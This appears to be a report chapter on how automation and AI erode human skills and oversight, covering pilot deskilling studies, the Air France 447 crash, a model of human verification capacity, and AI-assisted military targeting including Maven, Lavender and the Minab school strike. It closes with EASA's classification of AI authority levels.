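In air traffic control, aircraft can get much closer together during a short delay. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute. If a controller needs two minutes to understand the traffic after the software fails, the aircraft will be 30 nautical miles closer before the first instruction. Weekly practice at separating aircraft would keep the controller's skills fresh, but the controller would still have to work out where that day's aircraft are going.

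### Which skills pilots lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored how well each pilot coped. A second pilot did routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

The pilots' handling of the controls had held up well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10 per cent of the time without the autopilot and 2 per cent of the time with it, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this group. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.)

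The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum approach altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the approach. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

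The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. Every pilot noticed that the altimeter was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude.

All 16 pilots had trained with radio beacons early in their careers, and none still practised with them, so forgetting is a likely explanation. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores for comparison. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. This fits the researchers' suggestion that pilots keep their skills by following the automation closely, but it may instead be that less able pilots pay less attention.

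German researchers found more decay in handling skills. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the study, which avoided skewing the sample towards confident pilots, who tend to volunteer. Towards the end of a simulated night flight, the autopilot failed and each pilot had to land by hand.

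| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Exceeded licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

With groups this small, the difference in the last row could be chance. But the captains' average deviation from the correct path was more than twice the first officers', which is much harder to explain by chance. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a far heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers' had included manual flying.

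In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from each fleet. Long-haul pilots again flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. This is stronger evidence that lack of practice matters, though the researchers did not assign pilots to fly more or less.

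Pilots may not notice their own skills declining. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues noted that the pilots had also rated their skills higher than the simulator results justified.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found in their 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became unreliable for about a minute, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped some of the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

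The aircraft was still flying normally. If the co-pilot at the controls had kept the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, it would have stayed near its altitude until the readings returned. Instead he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was too low for the computers to treat the readings as valid. When he lowered the nose, which was the right action, the warning came back, so he seemed to be making things worse.

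The captain had been resting, and reached the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was already falling, and he had to make sense of instruments that seemed to contradict each other. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned.

The captain's return is a clear case of the out-of-the-loop problem. The crash is a less clear case of forgotten skills, although Haslbeck and colleagues cite it as a sign of poor manual flying. According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. This means they had never learned these skills, rather than forgotten them. They had been able to fly the A330 across oceans without them because the automation almost always worked.

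Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar problem by making every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 worked out what had happened, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. The Air France crew's confusion was therefore not unusual, though most of Casner's pilots reacted to the first warning better than the Air France co-pilot did.

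### What the FAA has advised

In January 2013, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. The FAA suggested doing so when workload was low (NBAA, 2013). In a later alert, it asked airlines to include manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks.

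In 2016, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) extended the agency's advice on manual flying to cover monitoring and the management of automation. The FAA still lists the document as active, but its practices are recommended, so airlines can choose other methods.

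American rules require an airline pilot to make three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. At the rate they had been flying, the German long-haul captains would have made about ten landings in that time, but a quarter of them still exceeded the licensing limits.

Nuclear regulators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every licence holder also takes an annual operating test.

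### Why a better AI can leave a weaker backup

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff check work for errors with the help of an AI. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. In the model, skill fades without practice, and new training takes time to work.

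They measure checking ability with *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard score from the psychology of detection:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good work wrongly rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who is guessing scores 0, while someone who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good work scores 1.645. The squares of these scores add up if the sources of evidence are independent, so

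*d′*² = basic evidence + human expertise + AI checker.

In the paper's example, the strongest AI checker contributes 16, people's diminished expertise contributes 0.48, and basic evidence contributes 0.25. The total of 16.73 is enough to catch 99.3 per cent of errors when 5 per cent of good work is wrongly rejected. If the AI fails, only 0.73 is left, and people catch 21.5 per cent of errors. An organisation with a weak AI keeps far more expertise and catches many more errors in an outage.

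| AI checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with AI | Caught when AI first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The managers in this model stop paying for extra practice when the AI is strong, even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error, because an extra hour of practice prevents very few errors while the AI is working. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the strong AI still misses fewer errors (8.8 per cent, against 15 per cent with the weak one).

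That comparison assumes errors are no more common during outages. This is a poor assumption in war, because an enemy who can jam or damage the AI will attack while it is down. A commander may therefore prefer a guaranteed minimum performance during an outage to the best average performance. In the example, guaranteeing that people could always catch at least half the errors would raise costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the strong AI.

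None of these percentages come from a real organisation, and the result depends on the assumption that human skill and the AI can partly substitute for each other. If a better AI made expertise more useful, for example by raising questions only an expert could answer, the organisation might keep more of that expertise.

The closest measurement Gan and Gan cite comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The fall is consistent with deskilling, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could also explain it.

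An employer could look for the same decline by planting errors and testing reviewers without the AI. But Gan and Gan calculate that, in their example, a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones is too imprecise to detect the loss over a single period. The employer would have to pool results from several people or wait longer between tests.

### Skills that people have but don't use

An AI can also lower people's performance while their skills are still intact. Siddique worries that engineers search less widely for hazards once they have seen an AI's list, and he calls this the competence shadow. His model includes three other effects: checking the list takes up engineers' time, they doubt findings the AI did not make, and managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast.

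He assumes that an unaided engineer finds 85 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent. The four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find anything the AI missed to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10 per cent of its normal level. The engineer then finds only 8.6 per cent of the missing hazards instead of 85 per cent. Together they find

0.65 + (0.35 × 0.086) = 0.68,

or 68 per cent, which is worse than the engineer alone.

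Siddique says he chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them. Multiplying the effects may also count some of the loss twice, since a short schedule is one reason engineers search less. His formula implies that the AI would have to find about 84 per cent of hazards by itself for this arrangement to match the unaided engineer. He gives the threshold as 74 per cent, but with that figure the formula gives a total of only 76 per cent.

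He calculates that three engineers and the AI would find 88 per cent of the hazards if they worked separately and then combined their lists. The 68 per cent assumes only one engineer. If all three engineers see the AI's list first, his formula gives 73 per cent, so working separately still finds more. With only one engineer, working separately gives 84 per cent, slightly less than the engineer finds without the AI. This cannot be right, because adding a second list never removes hazards from the first. It happens because he allows for blind spots shared by people and the AI when he calculates the combined figure, but not when he calculates the engineer's own.

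Siddique's suggestion that engineers write their own list before consulting the AI gives the best result, at 90 per cent with one engineer. It also lets the engineer keep practising the whole task. Engineers who always start from the AI's list may eventually lose the ability to write one themselves, but his model does not cover changes over time.

### When the posts go too

Retraining can restore a person's skill, but it cannot replace colleagues who have left. Suppose the AI fails at the employer who kept one of five technicians to review its recommendations. If each job takes 20 minutes by hand, five technicians could do 120 jobs in an eight-hour shift, and one can do 24. If that technician is out of practice and needs 30 minutes a job, the number falls to 16. Regular practice would bring it back to 24, but not to 120. When Britain's flight-plan computers failed in 2023, the air traffic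 service could keep some flights moving because it still had staff to enter plans by hand.

The jobs that AI can most easily replace are often junior ones, in which people learn by doing routine work. Airline captains, for example, learn much of the job as co-pilots, so an airline that flew with one pilot would need another way to train captains. The damage can take years to appear. If becoming a senior inspector takes ten years and an employer stops hiring trainees today, those already in training will keep qualifying for the next decade, and the average experience of the staff will rise because there are fewer beginners. After that, no new senior inspectors will qualify.

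This argument rests more on reasoning than on data. Gan and Gan count departures as a loss of capability but did not study employers that had cut jobs. They cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how people learned to use a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. Beginners who work with an AI may therefore still learn, but employers cannot assume they will.

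Gan and Gan's model also shows why an employer can't rely on retraining after the AI fails. If a share *q* of capability survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to have an effect, the employer must start with at least

required capability ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1).

Suppose an air traffic service needs 100 qualified people to work without its AI, loses 10 per cent of them a year and takes four years to train recruits. It must have 100 ÷ 0.9³, or about 137, qualified people on the day it withdraws the AI. If training took eight years, it would need 209. Hiring experienced people from elsewhere would reduce these numbers, but would be difficult if other employers had made the same cuts. The service would also have to take some of its remaining experts off the work to teach the recruits.

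### Can employers prevent the loss?

Simulators can preserve some skills. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. The evidence that simulators prepare people for surprises is less convincing. The German captains had four simulator sessions a year, and Casner's pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faulty instruments than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

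Scheduled manual work has better support, because the German studies link recent practice to more accurate flying. But no study described here randomly assigned airline pilots to regular manual practice, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. What pilots practise also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study sometimes flew without the autopilot but left the flight director on, and Casner and his colleagues thought this probably did too little to keep the pilots' instrument reading sharp. Traffic planners might likewise need to work occasionally from the original weather and schedule data, instead of correcting the software's draft plan.

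People also gain skills as they lose others. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that generative AI moves difficult work from its users to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists. The paper is conceptual, and its examples come from banking and customer service, so it is weak evidence about aviation. Those specialists may prevent some failures, but their skills do not help a pilot who has to land without the autopilot.

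Automation may still be worth having even if skills fade. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying but also credits automation with substantially improving flight safety. An airline that stopped using autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would probably have more accidents.

Some skills can disappear without harm because nobody will need them again. Airline pilots cannot navigate by the stars, and few passengers are worse off for it. But it is easy to misjudge which skills these are. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable GPS.

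Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another reliable check or can safely delay the decision. If SMART failed, for example, the FAA could hold departures on the ground while planners worked more slowly, and the main consequence would be delay. Airline crews, however, need to keep their flying skills because they would have no time to relearn them if the automation failed in flight.

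## What has happened where AI feeds military targeting?

Air-defence crews have even less time than airline pilots to work out whether a machine is right. The United States has used highly automated air defences since the 1980s, and its two best-known disasters with them came from opposite mistakes. In 1988, sailors on the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although the ship's automated defence system, Aegis, had tracked it correctly. In 2003, soldiers relied on the Patriot missile system when it misidentified friendly aircraft. Both systems followed rules that engineers had written. Armed forces have since started using machine learning, and most recently language models, in the slower work of choosing targets for air strikes.

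### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot and Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar and can label each one friendly, unknown or hostile. Both can fire automatically, with the crew on the loop. In a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. An American F-16 pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an Iraqi one. A British military inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

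The Army had prepared its crews to trust the Patriot system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves little time to respond. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, which required a soldier to confirm the shot, and the soldier still approved firing at a wrongly identified target.

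The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to that war. Engineers had designed them for heavy missile attacks, but the board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software detected every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would identify 99.975 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but half of its missile alarms would be false. A crew that knew only the first figure could not tell how likely an alarm was to be false.

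The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported a descending fighter. The captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people on board the aircraft died. The crew expected an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The large shared screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare successive readings on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

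The Navy involves more people before a missile is fired. Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. But it also tells a crew that is short of time and gets no correct response to assume that the contact is an enemy, so training crews to doubt the equipment doesn't necessarily make them slower to fire.

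Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine, training and staffing can build automation bias into an organisation, even when another uses much the same technology differently. This is plausible, but both services have used their systems successfully for decades, and a handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. The manual is also weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, because it appeared three years after the disaster.

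### How a place becomes a target

Defending a ship means reacting to something already on its way. An air campaign starts with a search for things to attack. Armed forces divide the work in different ways, but it usually runs roughly like this:

1. *Collect.* Satellites, drones and listening stations gather images and signals. AI can transcribe, translate and sort them.
2. *Identify.* Analysts decide what a building is or who a person is. Image-recognition software can pick out vehicles, launchers or new construction.
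3. *Nominate.* Someone proposes the place or person as a target and gives a location and a reason. Software can generate proposals by matching patterns across databases.
4. *Prioritise.* Planners rank the proposals and choose a weapon for each. Software can do both and recommend the result.
5. *Check.* Analysts confirm that the intelligence is current, lawyers assess whether the attack is legal, and others look for schools and hospitals and estimate civilian deaths. Software can flag old images or records that disagree.
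6. *Approve.* A commander with the necessary authority accepts or rejects the target.
7. *Strike.* A crew or a missile carries out the attack, and analysts then assess the damage.

The commander who approves a target normally relies on a file that other people and systems have assembled. If the record from the second step describes a school as a naval base, planners can still rank the target sensibly, choose a suitable weapon and calculate the blast correctly. Only the fifth step is likely to expose the mistake, and it is the easiest step to shorten when a commander wants more targets.

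### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video with machine learning. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, covers much more of the targeting process. Officials described it as a tool the Pentagon used to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping within one program, cutting hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

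Maven now combines older kinds of AI with a generative model. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, even though Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

Supporters of Maven often say that it lets about 20 people do work that took more than 2,000 in 2003. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 CSET report by Emelia Probasco. She studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had developed its use of Maven through exercises. She compared the corps's targeting cell with the one that supported the invasion of Iraq, a cell reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

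That comparison covers only output and doesn't establish that the smaller cell chose targets as accurately. It also comes from an exercise, and in a war the enemy hides and the maps may be wrong. The 20 people depend on analysts elsewhere to maintain the intelligence records, and working faster doesn't correct any that are out of date.

Cutting staff also reduces the time available for each target. Suppose a cell has to deal with 1,000 targets in 24 hours and each person works one 12-hour shift. With 2,000 people, the cell could spend 24 hours of one person's time on each target, compared with about 14 minutes if it had 20 people. If Maven saves the staff from copying data between programs, 14 minutes may be enough for a simple case, but it leaves little time for a puzzling one.

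A targeting officer in the same corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites older tests in which Maven was about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts were 84 per cent accurate. If these figures applied to the officer's work, people alone would make about five mistakes an hour among 30 targets, while Maven would make 32 among 80. The officer would have to catch 27 of Maven's mistakes to bring the total down to five. Maven has probably improved since those tests, but neither its makers nor the Pentagon has published results that would show by how much.

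### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used two systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender helps identify people. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that his intelligence staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting.

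Most public information about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said staff had checked a sample of several hundred, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then received permission to use its lists widely. One officer said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

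If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the full list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would remove women, but it would miss a man who shared a militant's name or was using a phone that a militant had once owned. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names this way in about 206 hours and still approve nearly all the mistaken ones. Spending more time on each name would not have helped much if reviewers still checked only whether the target was male.

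The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. It had earlier said that the aim with Gospel was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the human researcher's identification.

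These accounts are partly compatible, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. An army can require an independent examination of each target while its staff spend only 20 seconds on it. But the officers were anonymous, and their experience may not represent every unit. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected. A "complete match" between reviewers and the machine would not settle it, because reviewers who simply copied the machine would get the same result.

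### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to the Washington Post's March story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials confirmed to the Post that an initial investigation pointed to the American military, and the error probably lay in the intelligence behind the target list. CNN's sources said in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which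 ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

Later reporting explained why the site's record was out of date. Satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade, including walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation. The main database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

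There was little time to find the mistake. More than 1,000 American strikes hit targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise the target list. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff. Hundreds of new locations had also been added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*.

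Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that investigators found some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The account describes an error of omission. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

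However, CNN found that the military's systems did warn users to verify old intelligence again. Three of its sources described repeated alerts built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. If that is right, part of the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because the commanders overrode good automated advice.

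Both accounts could be true if different people were using different parts of the process, or if staff lower down assumed that someone else had dealt with the alerts. The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. If hundreds of Iranian sites had old records, the same warning would appear beside hundreds of targets, and commanders would have to check or drop all of them. But they could have dropped them, because the United States had decided when the war would begin.

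### Did AI nominate the school?

Nobody has shown publicly that AI selected the Minab school as a target, though some reports come close. The Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and prioritising targets during the operation. According to The Decoder, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) goes furthest, saying Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the school site. But this is a second-hand summary, and The New Indian Express, working from the same investigation, concluded that the available reporting did not establish that AI had independently decided to attack the school.

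Other evidence suggests that people were at fault. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets". Semafor's sources blamed humans and stale data, and said reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. American officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, so the location may have entered the list while the compound was still in use, before anyone connected Maven to a language model. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry.

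Part of the disagreement may come from the word "nominate". If an analyst listed the compound in 2012, and in 2026 Maven retrieved the entry, ranked it highly and matched it with a Tomahawk, it would be fair to say both that a person chose the target and that Maven recommended it. The number 1,000 causes similar confusion, because some reports use it for the targets that AI suggested and others for the targets that the military struck. Only the system's logs could show how many of the suggested targets were struck.

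People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer raised doubts, but nobody stopped the attack. The outdated record could likewise have led a staff working without AI to target the school in Minab.

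Even if the software made no mistakes of its own, AI may have made the disaster more likely by increasing the number of targets the staff could process. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a staff that prepares 50 targets a day will take almost three weeks on average to reach a bad one, and someone may correct the record in the meantime. A staff that prepares 1,000 a day will, on average, reach one on the first day.

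### An unpublished investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school, an American official told the Associated Press. Yet after more than 120 days the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, according to the AP's reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, Reuters reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

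The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that CENTCOM had not ordered this review by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

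An American official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the agencies that would have carried out that stage might have contributed to the error. CENTCOM received the investigation's findings in April, but the official said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The need for further examination is a reasonable explanation for a delay in assigning blame, but it is harder to see why it would prevent the Pentagon from saying which database was wrong and which checks people skipped.

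By October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that period would not start while the investigation is ongoing, as the Pentagon still describes it. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report remained unpublished.

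Most of the detailed account therefore rests on anonymous officials. News organisations with separate sources agree that the intelligence was old, so this is the most secure finding. The claims about over-reliance on Maven depend much more on Bloomberg. Nobody outside the government has seen the system's logs, the target file or the name of the person who approved the strike, so outsiders cannot tell how long anyone looked at the file or whether the 2019 note was visible in Maven.

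In a non-binding report, the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The laws of war require the attacking force to take these precautions, whether its staff or its software assembled the target list.

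### Does an approval button prove control?

In 2022, the Pentagon started building a programme to prevent such mistakes. It planned to hire specialists who would help commanders understand where civilians were and learn from earlier strikes. These specialists matter for AI targeting because they would normally check whether a supposed naval base shows signs of civilian use, such as a playground. The department's inspector general reviewed its civilian-harm work in May 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

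On 16 September, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses said that a person's approval might not ensure control over decisions that AI had shaped. The commission cannot pass laws, and its witnesses offered arguments rather than measurements. But the Patriot crews in semi-automatic mode are a real example of what they described, because the crews had an approval button and used it to fire at the wrong aircraft.

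To show that a commander controlled a strike, the military would need to record what the commander saw, how old each piece of intelligence was, and whether anyone had checked it against a source the software had not used, as well as the approval itself. A count of rejected targets would help only if the records also showed whether those targets were bad. The commander would also need a practical way to reject a target. An officer who could reject a doubtful target only by delaying the whole opening assault had less control than someone looking at the approval screen would think.

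### Speed, precision and a person's decision

The military says that AI prepares decisions that people then make. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI systems helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing published about Minab contradicts the claim that humans formally held this authority.

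Speed has military value. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes, and finding it sooner can prevent it from firing at a city. A commander who can see drone video, intercepted messages and the positions of friendly troops on one screen may also avoid mistakes that are easy to make with separate systems. The three 2003 incidents, for example, happened partly because the units involved had a poor shared picture of who was where.

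But this argument depends on whether the target can move. The attackers could have spent another day checking a school building or a naval base without losing the target. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare old and new satellite images of a site, checking 1,000 fixed sites would take 250 hours, which 32 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. The true figure might be several times higher, but it would still be small for a campaign that officials had been preparing for years. Surprise is the stronger reason for speed at the start of a war, because Iran could have moved weapons and commanders once the first missiles landed. That is a reason to strike many targets together, but it doesn't explain why the checking had to wait until the last moment.

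Precision has a similar limit. Better software could save lives by helping planners choose a smaller warhead or an hour when fewer people are nearby. An accurate missile also kills fewer bystanders than an inaccurate one if the target is correct. In Minab, the missiles were aimed at the wrong target, so greater accuracy would have made no difference. Cooper has told Congress that CENTCOM is working to reduce civilian harm, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject at its headquarters in Tampa.

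AI could also help with the check that failed. After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. Software that compares new images with old ones might well have detected the walls and the playground. Checking targets is a safer use of AI than nominating them, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, while a wrongly nominated target can lead to deaths. Staff still need to know exactly what the tool checks, since some reportedly believed before the war that Maven was already doing this job.

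## What do aviation authorities require?

Outsiders still cannot tell how much control the person who approved the Minab strike really had. Aviation regulators try to settle who controls what before a system enters service. EASA classifies each AI system by how much authority it takes from its user, using a detailed scheme set out in a March 2024 concept paper known as Issue 02. Manufacturers can already use the paper in certification projects. It is not law, but EASA is turning it into rules.

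### EASA's levels

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 1 (assistance), the AI informs or advises and a person makes every decision. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the AI can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the AI has full authority, and people either watch from a distance or are not involved.

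| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicting an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
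| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |
| 3B | Does the same without supervision | None | A drone that flies with nobody watching |

The FAA's SMART would probably be Level 1B, because it recommends changes that people accept or reject. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for software that analyses data in the background and has no link to a decision.

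Boeing's auto-taxi system shows how Level 2A works. It receives the controller's radio clearance, reads it back and plans a route. Once the crew confirm the route, the system steers, brakes and sets the thrust. When a laser sensor detects an obstacle, the aircraft stops, follows it or goes round it. The pilot who would normally steer watches the system and can disconnect it.

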